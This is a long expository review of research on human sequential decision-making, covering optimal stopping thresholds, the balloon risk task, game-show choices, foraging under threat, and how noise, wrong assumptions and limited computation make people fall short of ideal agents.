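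The possibility of a superb restaurant makes searching more worthwhile. With 28 nights left, the ideal threshold is 68 for the triangular distribution, 84 for the uniform, 137 for the exponential and 157 for the power law. On the last night, the threshold is 50 for all four, because a new restaurant is then worth only its average score.

Researchers rarely see how people choose late in such a task, because by then nearly everyone has found a good restaurant. Even in a seven-night stay, someone who tried a new restaurant every night would have only a 1 in 64 chance of reaching the last night without a score above 50. For most participants, Christian and colleagues therefore secretly kept the scores of new restaurants below the ideal threshold during the first part of the stay, which ranged from one seventh to six sevenths of the nights.

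They estimated the threshold at each point as the score at which people were equally likely to go back and to try somewhere new. It fell in a straight line:

threshold = *a* + *m* × (nights left / total nights)

The slope *m* was the same for all twelve combinations of distribution and length of stay, while the starting level *a* varied. Lines based on the proportion of nights left described people's choices better than lines based on the number left or the number gone, and every straight-line model described them better than the ideal curve. The starting level was highest for the exponential and power-law distributions, lower for the uniform and lowest for the triangular, which is the correct order. But people did not adapt correctly to the length of the stay. Halfway through 28 nights, the ideal threshold for the uniform distribution is 79, compared with 73 halfway through 14 nights, because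 there are more nights left to enjoy a discovery. People's thresholds at the same proportion of nights left were instead lower in longer stays.

People also explored more in the first few nights than the line predicts. Christian and colleagues suggest that people were reluctant to commit to the first restaurant they tried because they had never done the task before. Two earlier experiments in which people played repeatedly support this. Song, Bnaya and Ma (2019) used normally distributed values and several horizons, and Sang, Todd, Goldstone and Hills (2020; not the Sang of the reversal experiments) used equally likely values. In both, thresholds fell in a straight line, without the extra early exploration, and performance improved with practice.

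The hidden limit on scores complicates these estimates. A person who keeps finding mediocre restaurants may reasonably doubt that the 84 samples were typical, and so lower their standards. People on long stays had more time to become suspicious, which might partly explain their lower thresholds.

Participants whose scores were not limited earned nearly as much as the ideal agent. The best straight line also does almost as well as the ideal curve, so Christian and colleagues regard the rule as a sensible way to save effort. But as with buying signals, even cruder rules come close to the optimum, so high scores are weak evidence of which rule people use. Over seven nights with values from 0 to 1, the ideal diner expects a total of 4.91. A diner who stays at the first restaurant to meet a fixed threshold of 0.65 expects 4.89. One who settles for the first above-average restaurant expects 4.75,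 or 97% of the maximum.

### Straight lines for airline tickets

Baumann and colleagues had already found thresholds that changed linearly in a task where people could not go back to an earlier option. In each of 200 rounds, 129 people saw up to ten ticket prices, one at a time, and had to buy one ticket. Prices were normally distributed around $180 with a standard deviation of $20, and participants learned this distribution in advance. The aim was to pay as little as possible, so the threshold is the highest price a person would accept, and it rises during the round.

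The ideal maximum price rises slowly and then quickly, from about $156 for the first ticket to $157 for the second, $162 for the fifth, $172 for the eighth and $180 for the ninth. The last step is large because a shopper who refuses the ninth ticket must take the tenth, whatever it costs. A maximum that rises by the same amount with each ticket can't match this pattern. People bought too readily at first and were too choosy from about the seventh ticket. They accepted only 28% of the ninth tickets they saw, as if their maximum were about $168, although half of those tickets were worth buying. On average they stopped at ticket 4.7, compared with 5.2 for the ideal agent.

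A straight line described these choices almost as well as a model with nine separate thresholds, and better than a version of the ideal curve that could shift and tilt. People earned only about 6% less than the ideal agent. That figure is approximate because the bonus depended on where the chosen ticket fell between the cheapest and most expensive in its sequence, while the ideal maximum prices minimize the expected price.

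In a second experiment, which showed where the rule fails, some people shopped where cheap tickets were plentiful and others where they were rare. The ideal agent searches longer when bargains are plentiful. People instead searched longer when bargains were rare, as does an agent restricted to the best straight line. They bought too soon in the plentiful market and kept searching too long in the scarce one, where they also lost the most compared with the ideal agent. People showed the same early buying and late refusals in a third experiment, which used real prices for 60 products from Amazon.

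### Thresholds that are too high or too low

Baumann and colleagues describe the shape of people's thresholds but don't explain why people choose them. *Subjective optimality in finite sequential decision-making* (Sin, Seon and colleagues, 2021) proposes that people plan correctly but value the outcomes differently from the experimenter. In its first experiment, 20 people saw up to five numbers between 0 and 150 and earned the value of the one they accepted. Their thresholds were 8.5 points too high on average.

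In the proposed model, a person has a reference point *r*, the result they expect to get. They feel a number *v* above it as a gain and one below it as a loss:

subjective value = (*v* − *r*)^ρ if *v* is at least *r*, and −(*r* − *v*)^ρ otherwise

If ρ is 1, the person behaves like the ideal agent. If it is below 1, each further point of gain or loss matters less than the one before. The average estimates were 110.5 for *r* and 0.62 for ρ. With one random number still to come, the ideal agent accepts anything above 75. A person with these average values would see 75 as a clear loss, because it is well below *r*, and would gamble on the last number for a chance to avoid that loss. By the formula, that person would refuse anything below about 88.

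The model makes a prediction that the ideal policy rules out. With one more number to come, it shouldn't matter how many chances the round started with. But people who start with more chances expect more, so their reference point should be higher and they should be harder to please. A second experiment tested this with separate groups. Sin and colleagues took the estimates from the five-chance group and changed only the reference point, in line with the expected payoff:

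| Chances at the start | Ideal threshold at the second-to-last chance | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 | 78.5 | 79.3 |
| 5 | 75 | – | 90.4 |
| 10 | 75 | 92.6 | 93.5 |

The predictions are very close, but each group had only 20 to 23 people, so the difference between five and ten chances could easily be random variation.

Sin and colleagues also dispute that thresholds fall in a straight line. In their first experiment, people's thresholds fell by 4.7 points from the first chance to the second, 5.4 from the second to the third and 15.4 from the third to the fourth, compared with ideal drops of about 7, 11 and 19. People adjusted too little, but their thresholds fell faster near the end, which a straight line doesn't allow. Even so, the linear model fitted individual choices about as well as Sin and colleagues' own model. The straight line may be a good approximation that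 fails most visibly at the last step, or people may use it more when values are normally distributed than when they are evenly spread.

Making people wait 1.5 to 2.5 seconds before answering reversed the main error, and their early thresholds fell below the ideal ones. Sin and colleagues explain this by adding a penalty for waiting to the model. If people dislike spending time on a round, accepting a mediocre number early may be reasonable, even though it lowers their pay. The same penalty might help explain why Baumann and colleagues' online shoppers, who had 200 rounds to get through, bought too early at first. It wouldn't explain why they became too choosy later, but a high reference point might.

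### Learning from repeated searches

Baumann and colleagues' shoppers did no better late in the 200 rounds than at the start. Several earlier experiments on secretary problems had also found no learning, even with extra feedback and money at stake. Goldstein and colleagues noticed that people in these experiments typically either knew the distribution beforehand or saw only ranks, so they had little to learn about what counts as a good value.

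In one online experiment, players opened up to 7 or 15 boxes of money and won only if they stopped at the box with the most. They knew nothing about the amounts to expect, but the distribution stayed the same from game to game. In total, 6,537 unpaid players completed 48,336 games.

In their first game, players stopped at about a quarter of the values that were too low to accept and at no more than three quarters of those they should have accepted. Their chance of stopping depended little on the value in the box. From about the second or third game, they behaved as if they had thresholds, which fell as the boxes ran out. Over the first ten games, the share of wins rose by about 25 percentage points, to within five to ten points of the maximum for someone who knows the distribution. The pattern was much the same among those who played at least seven times, which suggests that the improvement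 was not simply due to better players playing more games.

By the fourth game with seven boxes, the estimated thresholds were statistically indistinguishable from the ideal ones. These estimates pool all players, however, so some people's thresholds could have been too high and others' too low. People learned a little more slowly than an idealized learner that knew the best thresholds as percentiles and had to learn only the distribution. That learner reached the maximum in seven games or fewer.

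These results suggest that people quickly learn what a good offer looks like but have more trouble improving how they lower their standards. However, Song and colleagues saw improvement in people who played the restaurant task repeatedly. Feedback in secretary problems is unreliable because a player who stops too early may still win by luck. Goldstein and colleagues' players were more likely to stop too early again in the next game if they had won, though this effect had disappeared by the fifth game.

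### Whether people hold thresholds at all

In all these experiments, the researchers inferred thresholds from choices, so anyone who prefers higher values and becomes less demanding over time will appear to have a falling threshold, however they make their decisions. *Cognitive models of sequential choice in the optimal stopping task* describes a model that produces such behaviour without any thresholds. The model stores earlier boxes and the results of accepting or passing them, then selects the action that worked better in similar cases.

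Bugbee and Gonzalez (2025), in *Setting and Adjusting Thresholds in an Optimal Stopping Task*, tested the idea by asking people for their thresholds. In each of 50 sequences, 143 participants tried to pick the highest of ten values hidden in boxes. One group made choices without stating thresholds. Before opening each box, the other two groups had to state the lowest value they would accept, and for one of these groups the stated threshold was binding.

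| Group | Found the highest value | Average number of boxes opened |
|---|---|---|
| No stated threshold | 46% | 5.1 |
| Binding threshold | 38% | 3.6 |
| Non-binding threshold | 34% | 3.2 |
| Ideal agent | about 61% | 5.9 |

Stating a threshold made people stop sooner and do worse. It should have made little difference if they normally chose by comparing each value with a threshold. The thresholds they stated also did not fall reliably from box to box or improve with practice, although people's accuracy did improve.

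Bugbee and Gonzalez report that people in the non-binding group followed their own thresholds on only 20.7% of boxes, and that they were right 18% of the time when they followed them and 40% of the time when they didn't. These figures are hard to believe. Someone who ignored their thresholds would still agree with them about half the time by chance. The stated thresholds averaged 59, and a box worth 59 or less has at most a 3% chance of being the best of ten. People who accepted boxes below their threshold could therefore hardly have been right 40% of the time unless they had set it unusually high. The results would make sense if the analysis had swapped the two categories, so that people followed their thresholds on about 79% of boxes and did better when they followed them. The same swap may also have affected the results for the simulated agents, which supposedly followed their threshold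 only 25.6% of the time, even though it was defined as the value at which they had no preference between accepting and passing.

The comparison between the groups doesn't depend on those figures, and it is good evidence that people can't easily state a useful threshold, though it doesn't rule out that they use one without stating it. Sin and colleagues found that people took longest over numbers close to their estimated threshold for that chance, and that the numbers they were slowest to judge got lower as the round went on. People seem to compare an offer with some standard, even if they couldn't say in advance what it is.

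### Prices that rise or fall

The ideal threshold also depends on any trend in the offers. The searcher should wait longer if offers are getting better and accept sooner if they are getting worse. Lee and Chong (2024), in *Strategies people use buying airline tickets*, describe a 1981 experiment by Shapira and Venezia in which average values rose or fell steadily over the sequence. People responded to the trend, but tended to stop too early when values were rising and too late when they were falling, as they would if they underestimated the trend.

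Lee and Chong used a more realistic pattern of prices. Their 46 participants had 12 opportunities to buy a ticket, from a year before the flight to the day before. Typical prices dipped slightly between six and two months before the flight, then climbed steeply. The screen showed the price distribution for every date. The highest price an ideal buyer would accept stays near $370 until about two months before the flight, then rises because waiting becomes expensive.

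People paid roughly $10 to $20 more per ticket than the ideal agent, but much less than someone buying at random. The prices they accepted overlapped with those they refused far more than in other stopping tasks. Lee and Chong compared nine possible strategies and concluded that most people used some maximum price, while others went mainly by the date, buying within a certain period almost regardless of the price. Going by the date worked fairly well because typical prices depended so much on it. Participants did not improve over 50 rounds, but they had little reason or opportunity to, because they earned a flat hourly rate and never saw the prices that came after they bought.

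## Planning ahead when a choice can lose everything

In some decisions, going on too long can wipe out everything gained so far. A gambler can lose a whole evening's winnings on the last bet, and a factory that puts off maintenance can lose the machine. By contrast, a shopper who waits too long to buy a plane ticket pays more but still gets to fly. When a choice can lose everything, the decision maker has to weigh at each step what they could gain by continuing against the chance of that loss.

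### The balloon task

The best-known laboratory version is the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, which Carl Lejuez and colleagues published in 2002. Participants press a key to inflate a balloon on a screen, and each pump adds a small sum to a temporary bank. They can cash out at any time and go on to the next balloon, but if the balloon bursts first, they lose whatever is in the temporary bank. Participants usually play 30 balloons.

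In the standard version, a balloon is equally likely to burst at any of 128 pumps. It therefore survives *k* pumps with probability 1 − *k*/128, and a plan to make *k* pumps earns, on average,

*k* × (1 − *k*/128)

where the unit is the payment for one pump.

| Planned pumps | Average earnings per balloon |
|---|---|
| 30 | 23.0 |
| 50 | 30.5 |
| 64 | 32.0 |
| 100 | 21.9 |

The agent can also find the optimum by considering one pump at a time. Before the 64th pump it has accumulated 63 units, and the chance of a burst is 1 in 65. It would gain 1 unit with probability 64/65 and lose 63 with probability 1/65, so the 64th pump is just worth making, but the 65th is not. As in the restaurant problem, looking one step ahead is enough, in this case because the risk and the amount at stake both rise with every pump.

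People stop much sooner than is optimal. Younger adults typically make about half the optimal number of pumps, according to *Risky decision-making is associated with residential choice in healthy older adults*. Someone who always planned 30 pumps would earn 28% less than the optimum.

The usual score makes people look somewhat more cautious than they are, because it averages pumps only over the balloons that did not burst. Someone who aims for 20 pumps on half the balloons and 60 on the other half plans 40 on average but scores about 35, because more of the 60-pump balloons burst and are left out of the average.

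### When nobody explains the balloon

Most participants don't know the rule that determines when a balloon bursts. In *DAT1 Polymorphism Is Associated with Risk Taking*, participants were told only that a balloon could burst at any point between the first pump and filling the screen. Some experimenters reveal more, as in *The moderating role of legal emotions*, where participants learned in advance that the limit was between 1 and 128 pumps.

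Without that information, 64 pumps is the wrong benchmark for the first balloon. The best plan is half the largest number of pumps a balloon could take, so a person who guesses that the maximum is 60 should plan 30. They should then correct the guess from experience, because if they kept to 30 pumps for 30 balloons, they would expect 15 bursts but see only about seven. An ideal agent would also have reason to pump some early balloons further than seems best, since a burst reveals a balloon's exact limit and cashing out reveals only that the limit was higher.

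*Modeling behavior in a clinically diagnostic sequential risk-taking task* (Thomas Wallsten, Timothy Pleskac and Lejuez, 2005) presents models of how people learn the balloon task. The models differ in whether people believe that the risk rises with each pump or stays constant, and in whether they choose a number of pumps beforehand or decide afresh each time. *Evaluating Cognitive Sequential Risk-Taking Models* (Pleskac, 2004) reports how well the models fitted the choices of 58 people. Models with Bayesian learning fitted better than a simple rule that moved a target up or down after each balloon. But the best-fitting models assumed, wrongly, that every pump carries the same risk. Pleskac warns that these models may have fitted best partly because they are mathematically more flexible.

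Believing that every pump carries the same risk would eventually lead people to pump too much, so it can't explain why they stop early. If the risk per pump were a constant *p*, someone who valued every unit equally should plan about 1/*p* pumps. A person who makes 30 pumps per balloon sees one burst in roughly 113 pumps, so under this belief they should raise their plan to about 113. They would then see more bursts and raise their estimate of the risk. With long experience, their plan would settle at about 85 pumps, which is too many. Early stopping must have another cause, such as pessimistic first guesses, a dislike of risk or plain mistakes.

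### Caution or carelessness

The figure of 64 assumes that a person values the tenth unit as much as the first. Suppose instead that the value of earning *k* units is *k* to the power γ, with γ below 1, so that each further unit adds less. This is a concave utility, and the best plan becomes

128 × γ / (γ + 1)

The best plan is 43 pumps with γ = 1/2 and 32 with γ = 1/3, so a person with γ = 1/3 who stops at 32 has planned optimally.

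However, that explanation also implies that the same person would accept 13 cents instead of a 50% chance of a dollar, which is extreme caution over a trivial sum. They must also care about each balloon separately. Someone who cared only about the total would have much less reason for caution, because good and bad luck would partly cancel out over 30 balloons.

Mistakes can produce the same score. If a person aims for 64 pumps every time but has a 2% chance of cashing out by accident before each pump, they would average about 30 pumps on the balloons that didn't burst. As in the urn experiment, nobody can undo a mistaken stop. Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022) note in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* that most tasks make random choices look like risk seeking. In the balloon task, accidental stops look like caution, so the same careless person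 could seem risk seeking in one experiment and cautious in another.

The two explanations differ in how much stopping points vary. The cautious person stops near 32 pumps on every balloon that lasts that long, while the careless person stops anywhere from the first few pumps to 64.

Researchers can also change the task so that the best plan changes by a known amount. Pleskac had 71 people play a fishing game in which each red fish paid five cents, and catching the single blue fish ended the trip and lost that trip's earnings. In one version, players kept the fish they caught from a pond of 128, so the risk rose with each cast, as in the balloon task. In another, they returned each fish to a pond of 65, so the risk stayed constant. A risk-neutral player should cast about 64 times in both versions. A player with γ = 1/3 should cast 32 times when keeping the fish and about 21 times when returning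 them. The same attitude to risk should therefore account for a person's choices in both ponds.

To account for the differences between versions, Pleskac also had to add a distortion of the probabilities and a bias that varied over trials. But there was evidence of a real taste for risk, because the curvature of a player's utility was the only part of the model that correlated with the drug use they reported. Wallsten and colleagues had found a similar link with risky behaviour, but they had used such correlations to choose between their two best models, so Pleskac's result is better evidence.

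The raw balloon score is a poor measure of a person's taste for risk. Frey, Pantoja and Lob (2026) combined results from more than 200 studies and 51,932 people in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing 20 Years of Evidence*. Scores were reasonably stable when people repeated the task, but they differed little between groups that should differ in how much risk they take.

### Dependence on past luck

A stable taste for risk should not depend on how a person reached the present choice. Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Deal or No Deal?*, using 151 contestants on a television game show in the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. In the Dutch version, a contestant owns one of 26 briefcases, which contain prizes from €0.01 to €5 million. In each round, the contestant opens some of the other briefcases, which rules out those prizes, and then a banker offers to buy the contestant's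 briefcase. The first offers are usually below 10% of the average remaining prize, and later ones approach 100%.

Post and colleagues classed contestants as unlucky if their average remaining prize would be low for that round even after the best result from opening one more briefcase. They classed contestants as lucky if their average would be high even after the worst result.

| Share of offers accepted, rounds 2 to 9 | Unlucky | Neutral | Lucky |
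|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 14% | 31% | 25% |
| Germany | 3% | 17% | 13% |
| United States | 8% | 18% | 14% |

Unlucky contestants refused the banker's offers more often, even though those offers were a higher percentage of the average remaining prize. In round 7, a Dutch contestant named Frank opened the briefcase containing €500,000, and his average remaining prize fell from €102,006 to €2,508. Two rounds later he refused €6,000 for an even chance of €10 or €10,000, which was worth €5,005 on average, and went home with €10. Poor planning can't explain that choice, because there were no later rounds.

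Unlucky contestants also play for smaller sums, and people may mind risk less when less is at stake. To separate the effect of luck from that of stakes, Post and colleagues had students play the game in a classroom with average prizes of about €40 or €400. Students stopped in round 6.9 on average at both prize levels. Past luck did affect their choices, and in the games with smaller prizes they accepted 3% of offers after bad luck and 21% after neutral luck.

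The evidence that good luck makes people bolder is weaker. In those games, lucky students accepted 19% of offers, only slightly less than neutral students did. In the Dutch show, lucky contestants accepted fewer offers than neutral contestants did in rounds 3 and 4, but more in each of the next four rounds.

Post and colleagues explain the pattern with a reference point that adjusts too slowly. A contestant who still expects a six-figure prize sees both €6,000 and €10,000 as losses, and gambles to reduce the loss. In the Dutch data, this model predicted 85% of choices correctly, compared with 76% for a model whose utility depended only on the amounts of money. The choices rule out a fixed utility for each sum of money, but not every form of expected utility, because a utility that changed with past results could also fit.

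### Foraging under threat

The balloon task and the last round of the game show need little planning. In *Heuristic and optimal policy computations in the human brain during sequential decision-making*, Korn and Bach (2018) designed a game in which players who look only one step ahead can lose everything. Players entered a virtual forest with one to five points of energy and earned money only if they still had energy after five days. Each day they could wait, which cost one point, or forage, which either gained points or cost two. There were two equally likely types of weather, each with its own chance of successful foraging and size of gain. Players knew the chances and gains for both types and saw the day's weather before choosing.

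In one forest, foraging succeeds 60% of the time in good weather and 10% in bad, and a success gains one point. For a player with two points of energy, the chances of survival by backward induction are:

| Days left | Weather | If the player forages now | If the player waits now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 60% | 100% |
| 1 | Bad | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | Good | 60% | 35% |
| 2 | Bad | 10% | 35% |

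With one day left, the player should wait whatever the weather. With two days left, waiting leaves one point of energy, so the player must forage the next day, even if the weather is bad. Foraging now is therefore better if today's weather is good. A player who plans only for today would wait, which cuts the chance of survival from 60% to 35%.

Korn and Bach compared eleven possible predictors of people's choices, including the chance of success, the expected gain, the player's energy, win-stay lose-shift, a one-day plan and the optimal five-day plan. The chance of success was the best single predictor, both in 28 people who played in a brain scanner and in 21 others. It was also a sensible cue to use, because simulated players who relied on it alone starved in 15% of forests, less often than those who relied on any other simple cue.

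But following the cue is sometimes a mistake. A player with one point of energy has to forage even when success is unlikely, because waiting means certain starvation. Korn and Bach tested which second predictor to add to the cue, and the optimal five-day plan improved the fit most. In the scanner group, this pair had an estimated 0.936 probability of being the most common among players, compared with other pairs that included the cue and after allowing for chance differences. In the smaller group, the same method could not show whether the five-day plan was a better second predictor than a simple indicator that energy was down to one point, although another measure favoured the plan.

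Response times also suggest that people used both the cue and the optimal plan. The two disagreed on 19% of choices in the scanner group. On those choices, people answered 91 milliseconds faster on average when they followed the cue. They were also slower in general when the cue and the plan disagreed more strongly.

This is good evidence that people considered more than the next day, since plans that looked fewer days ahead fitted their choices worse. It doesn't prove that they worked through all five days, because people who followed the cue but became bolder as their energy ran low would also seem to use the optimal plan to some extent. Combinations of the main cues did not fit better, but the choices came mostly from the first two days in a forest, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people adjust as the end approaches.

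### Repairing a machine before it fails

Errors were larger in a later experiment, though its task needed much less planning. In Tan and Basten's *Wait and See or Take Preventive Action?*, 180 students each looked after a simulated machine that earned 1 yuan per stage. The screen showed the chance of a breakdown, which rose by a random amount at every stage. Students could end the round by paying 1 yuan for maintenance, or wait and risk losing 4, 6 or 10 yuan.

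The best policy follows from comparing maintenance now with maintenance one stage later. Maintenance now costs 1. If the student waits, the machine fails with probability *p*, at a loss of *A*. If it survives, the next stage's income pays for the maintenance. The student should therefore wait while *p* × *A* is below 1, and maintain the machine once *p* exceeds 1/*A*. How fast the risk grows makes no difference, and because it never falls, looking further ahead would not change the answer.

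| Loss from a breakdown | Largest rise in risk per stage (percentage points) | Best risk at which to act | Students' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 15% |
| 6 | 5 | 17% | 16% |
| 4 | 5 | 25% | 17% |
| 4 | 10 | 25% | 24% |
| 4 | 15 | 25% | 27% |

The size of the loss should have strongly affected students' choices, but they hardly responded to it. They responded strongly to the speed, even though it should have had no effect. Removing the uncertainty about the next rise in risk did not help. When the risk grew by exactly 2.5 points per stage, the best stage for maintenance moved from the 4th to the 10th as the loss fell from 10 to 4, but the most common choice moved only from the 6th to the 7th. Tan and Basten saw much the same pattern among 39 maintenance researchers and practitioners who played without pay at a workshop.

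One explanation is that people partly go by how long the machine has been running. Tan and Basten tested this by keeping the risk of a breakdown at 10% throughout, with a loss of 4 or 6. Maintenance is then never worth buying, yet students bought it in 24% and 33% of rounds. Purchases peaked at the 8th stage when the loss was 4 and at the 6th when it was 6. Random mistakes don't explain this pattern, because they would have been most common at the first stage, which every round reaches. Ordinary risk aversion doesn't explain it either, because it usually stays the same or weakens as a person's earnings grow. The students may have felt that a breakdown was due, or wanted to protect what they had earned.

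Tan and Basten attribute the behaviour mainly to anticipated regret, and to a lesser extent to loss aversion and distorted probabilities. A model with all three fitted best, but this is weak evidence about the causes because the estimated strength of loss aversion ranged from −4.1 to 8.7, depending on which other causes the model included.

### Where people cut a plan short

In *Decision prioritization and causal reasoning in decision hierarchies*, Zylberberg (2021) studied a problem too large for anyone to plan exactly. Four people searched for a target at the end of one of eight paths through a tree that forked three times. At each fork, they could give up one point to briefly see moving dots, whose direction showed which branch to take. The direction was sometimes hard to see. They lost three points for a wrong guess at the end of a path and earned ten for finding the target.

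An ideal agent would add up the evidence from repeated glimpses, as it does with chips from a bag. Participants instead seemed to judge each glimpse separately, discarding it if it was too weak and looking again. Once they had chosen a branch, they treated the choice as settled rather than carrying their doubts forward. At least 97% of the time, they followed a glimpse by looking again at the same fork or moving down one of its branches. They rarely went back up to check an earlier decision.

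They did partly allow for the later consequences of a mistake, looking more often and choosing more accurately at the top of the tree, where a wrong turn makes everything below it useless. They also kept some record of how sure they had been, and used it when a path turned out to be wrong. Suppose a person was 95% sure at the first fork, 60% at the second and 95% at the third. If the path proves wrong, Bayes' rule gives an 83% chance that the first turn was right and the second wrong, so the person should recheck the second fork.

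## Where the lost reward goes: noise, wrong assumptions and limited computation

A task score shows how much reward a person lost but not why. In the balloon task, for example, a cautious person and a careless one can end up with the same score. Suppose three people each see three chips drawn from one of Edwards's bags and guess which bag the chips came from. The ideal agent goes with the majority colour and is right 78% of the time.

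Anna also goes with the majority, but gives the opposite answer by mistake 15% of the time. Ben believes there is a 40% chance between draws that the experimenter replaces the bag with one picked at random. Given that belief, following the last chip is the best choice under Bayes' rule, whatever came before it. Clara wants to save effort, so she looks only at the last chip. All three are right about 70% of the time.

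Anna loses reward to noise, Ben to a wrong assumption and Clara to limited computation. Only Clara uses a heuristic. After two reds and a blue, Anna usually says red, while Ben and Clara both say blue. To tell Ben from Clara, an experimenter would have to convince both that the bag never changes, then see whether either starts using the earlier chips.

### Separating the strategy from its execution

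Researchers who compare an ideal agent only with heuristics overlook people who use the optimal strategy but compute imprecisely. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* (Stengård and van den Berg, 2019) recommends a factorial method, which tests every strategy both with and without imprecise computation.

They had 30 people look at four ellipses and say whether one of them was a target. Targets tilted clockwise on average, and the other ellipses tilted counterclockwise. The ellipses appeared either for 67 milliseconds or until the person answered. In the brief displays some were long and narrow, which made their tilt easy to see, and others were rounder. When the two tilts are fixed, the ideal agent computes

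log odds of a target = ln[average of exp(2*μx*/*σ*²) over the four ellipses]

where *μ* is the tilt of a target, *x* is the tilt the person perceives and *σ* is the standard deviation of the error in perceiving it. A simple alternative is the maximum rule, which reports a target if the most clockwise ellipse tilts by more than some cut-off.

For example, suppose targets tilt by 5° one way and non-targets by 5° the other way. One ellipse looks like a target, and the other three, all round, look like non-targets. Suppose also that *σ* is 2.5° for a narrow ellipse and 5° for a round one. The odds of a target are then about 745 to 1 if the target-like ellipse is narrow and 2 to 1 if it is round, but the maximum rule treats both cases alike.

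Stengård and van den Berg compared seven strategies: the ideal one, a Bayesian one that ignores differences in reliability, and five heuristics. They tested a precise version of each and an imprecise one, with random error in the final calculation, which made 14 models. On average, people's ability to tell displays with a target from those without one was 18.1% below the optimum. In the brief displays, the imprecise ideal strategy clearly fitted best. When viewing time was unlimited, it practically tied with an imprecise maximum rule, because all the ellipses were equally easy to see and the two strategies made nearly the same predictions. They could identify people's strategy only when the displays mixed reliable and unreliable evidence.

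The estimated shortfall also depended on the limits Stengård and van den Berg had set on visual noise and random guessing in the Bayesian models. When they removed those limits, the shortfall dropped from 18.1% to 11.7%, because the estimated share of answers that were guesses rose from 3.7% to 13.7%. For some people that share was over half, which is hardly credible.

"Imprecise" here covers mistaken beliefs as well as noise. In simulations, Stengård and van den Berg gave an ideal observer four faults: two random errors in the calculation, and two mistaken beliefs about how much the tilts varied and how well the observer could see them. All four distorted the final log odds in much the same way. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people weigh visual evidence by its reliability, but it doesn't show whether they lose accuracy like Anna or like Ben.

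### Noise in seeing, inferring and choosing

A sequence of evidence helps researchers tell different kinds of noise apart, because each kind builds up differently over the sequence. Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, showed people 2 to 16 "cards", each a tilted striped pattern, at about three per second. The cards came from one of two or three decks whose tilts overlapped heavily, and people had to name the deck.

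The observed variability grew almost in proportion to the number of cards people saw, which rules out noise in the final choice as the main cause. That noise would add the same amount of error variance however many cards people had seen. Errors in interpreting each card or adding it to the total would accumulate, so 16 cards would produce about eight times as much error variance as two.

Errors in seeing the tilt would also build up, so a second experiment measured them directly. On half the trials, people heard a tone that meant they should classify only the last card. They could distinguish tilts about 2.4° apart. That figure would have to be about 21° for these errors to explain their mistakes over whole sequences.

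Drugowitsch and colleagues then fitted all three sources of error together. In the first experiment, errors in inference accounted for 88.7% of the variability in choices beyond what the ideal agent would show, errors in seeing for 5.8% and errors in choosing for 5.5%. In the second, the shares were 96.1% for inference, 1.1% for seeing and 3.2% for choosing. In simulations of the first experiment, errors in inference alone made 13% of choices differ from the ideal agent's, compared with 2% for errors in seeing and 3% for errors in choosing.

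How much each source contributes to the loss depends on the task. Stengård and van den Berg attributed 73% of the lost performance to vision and 27% to computation when people had only 67 milliseconds to see four ellipses. When people had unlimited time, computation accounted for 93%.

Errors in inference can be systematic. *Noise in Cognition*, a 2025 review, points out that deterministic calculations might also explain the first results of Drugowitsch and colleagues. Their third experiment tested for this by repeating every sequence later without telling participants. Someone with a fixed bias makes the same mistake both times, while someone with noisy inference may answer differently. About a third of the excess variability was systematic, including too much weight on recent cards, and about two thirds was random. The random part removed roughly 30% of the information in each card.

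The method counts a bias as systematic only if it stays the same throughout. Drugowitsch and colleagues checked for slowly drifting biases and found no sign of them, but a person who kept switching between rules could still look noisy. *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off* separates bias from noise without repeating anything, by comparing different combinations of balls that carry the same log odds. If people consistently treat such combinations differently, the difference isn't random noise.

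In a later test, people classified sequences correctly 76.9% of the time, compared with 87.0% for optimal inference with the same visual errors (Drevet, Drugowitsch and Wyart, *Efficient stabilization of imprecise statistical inference through conditional belief updating*).

### Not allowing for one's own noise

Noise can do further damage if people don't know about it. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* (Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues, 2019) reports six experiments in which people judged the average tilt of a group of striped patterns. People adjusted almost optimally when lower contrast made each pattern harder to see, but they did not adjust properly when more varied tilts made the patterns harder to combine. They then ignored base rates, were too confident and failed to opt out of difficult trials.

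A model that combined the patterns noisily, but weighted the result as if there were no noise, behaved the same way. To see how this produces base-rate neglect, suppose clockwise is the right answer on 75% of trials, so the prior log odds are 1.10 in its favour. The patterns seem to give log odds of 2.0 for counterclockwise. A person who trusts that figure gets a total of −0.90 and answers counterclockwise. But if errors in combining the patterns double the variance, the evidence should count for only 1.0, which makes the total 0.10 and clockwise slightly more likely. Part of the loss comes from noise and part from a wrong assumption about it, so a single percentage for "noise" would be misleading.

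### Discovering how the rewards arise

Ben's answers would be optimal if the bag changed as he believes. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) make the general point in *Optimal inference with suboptimal models* that people can infer optimally and still choose poorly if their beliefs don't match the task. In bandit tasks, for example, people can be wrong about whether the options are related.

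In *Structure Learning in Human Sequential Decision-Making*, Acuña and Schrater (2010) argue that people often have to find out for themselves how a task's rewards are generated. They had 16 volunteers play 32 games, averaging 48 choices each, with two slot machines. In half the games, set in one "room", the machines' reward rates were unrelated. In the other room, the machines were coupled, so that whenever one would have paid, the other would not. Nobody told the volunteers about the difference.

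The best choice differs between the two rooms. Suppose machine A has paid on five of nine tries and the player has never tried B. If the machines are unrelated, B's expected rate is 0.50 against A's 0.55, but the ideal agent tries B early in a game because it might be much better. If they are coupled, B's expected rate is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45 and the player does not need to explore, as in Ostwald and colleagues' two-button game. A player who suspects coupling has good reason to stay with A, but an experimenter who knows that the machines are unrelated would record this as too little exploration.

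An ideal learner works out the type of room from the results. Suppose one machine has paid on eight of ten tries and the other on seven of ten. These results are 5.4 times as likely if the two reward rates are unrelated as they are if the rates are coupled, meaning that they add up to one. A learner that initially gave coupling a probability of 50% would now give it 16%. If the second machine had paid on three of ten tries instead, the learner would give coupling a probability of 67%. The learner carries this belief into the next game in the same room, although the reward rates are new.

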